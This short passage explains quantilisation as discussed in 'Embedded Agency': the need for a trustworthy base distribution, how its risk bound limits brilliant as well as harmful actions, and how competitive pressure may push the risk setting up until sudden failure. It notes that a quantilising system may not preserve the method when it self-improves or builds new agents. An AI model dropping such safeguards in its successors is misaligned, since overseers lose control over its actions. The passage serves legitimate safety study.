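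*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour can supply one for familiar tasks, but they may contain no good action for a task people have never managed. Quantilisation can't make up for this because its bound limits rare brilliant actions as well as rare harmful ones. The method is most useful when actions much better than average are still fairly common.

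Someone also has to estimate how harmful ordinary actions are and decide how much risk to accept. *Embedded Agency* describes this risk setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A company under competitive pressure would have a reason to keep turning it. A quantilising system also has no particular reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or builds new agents.
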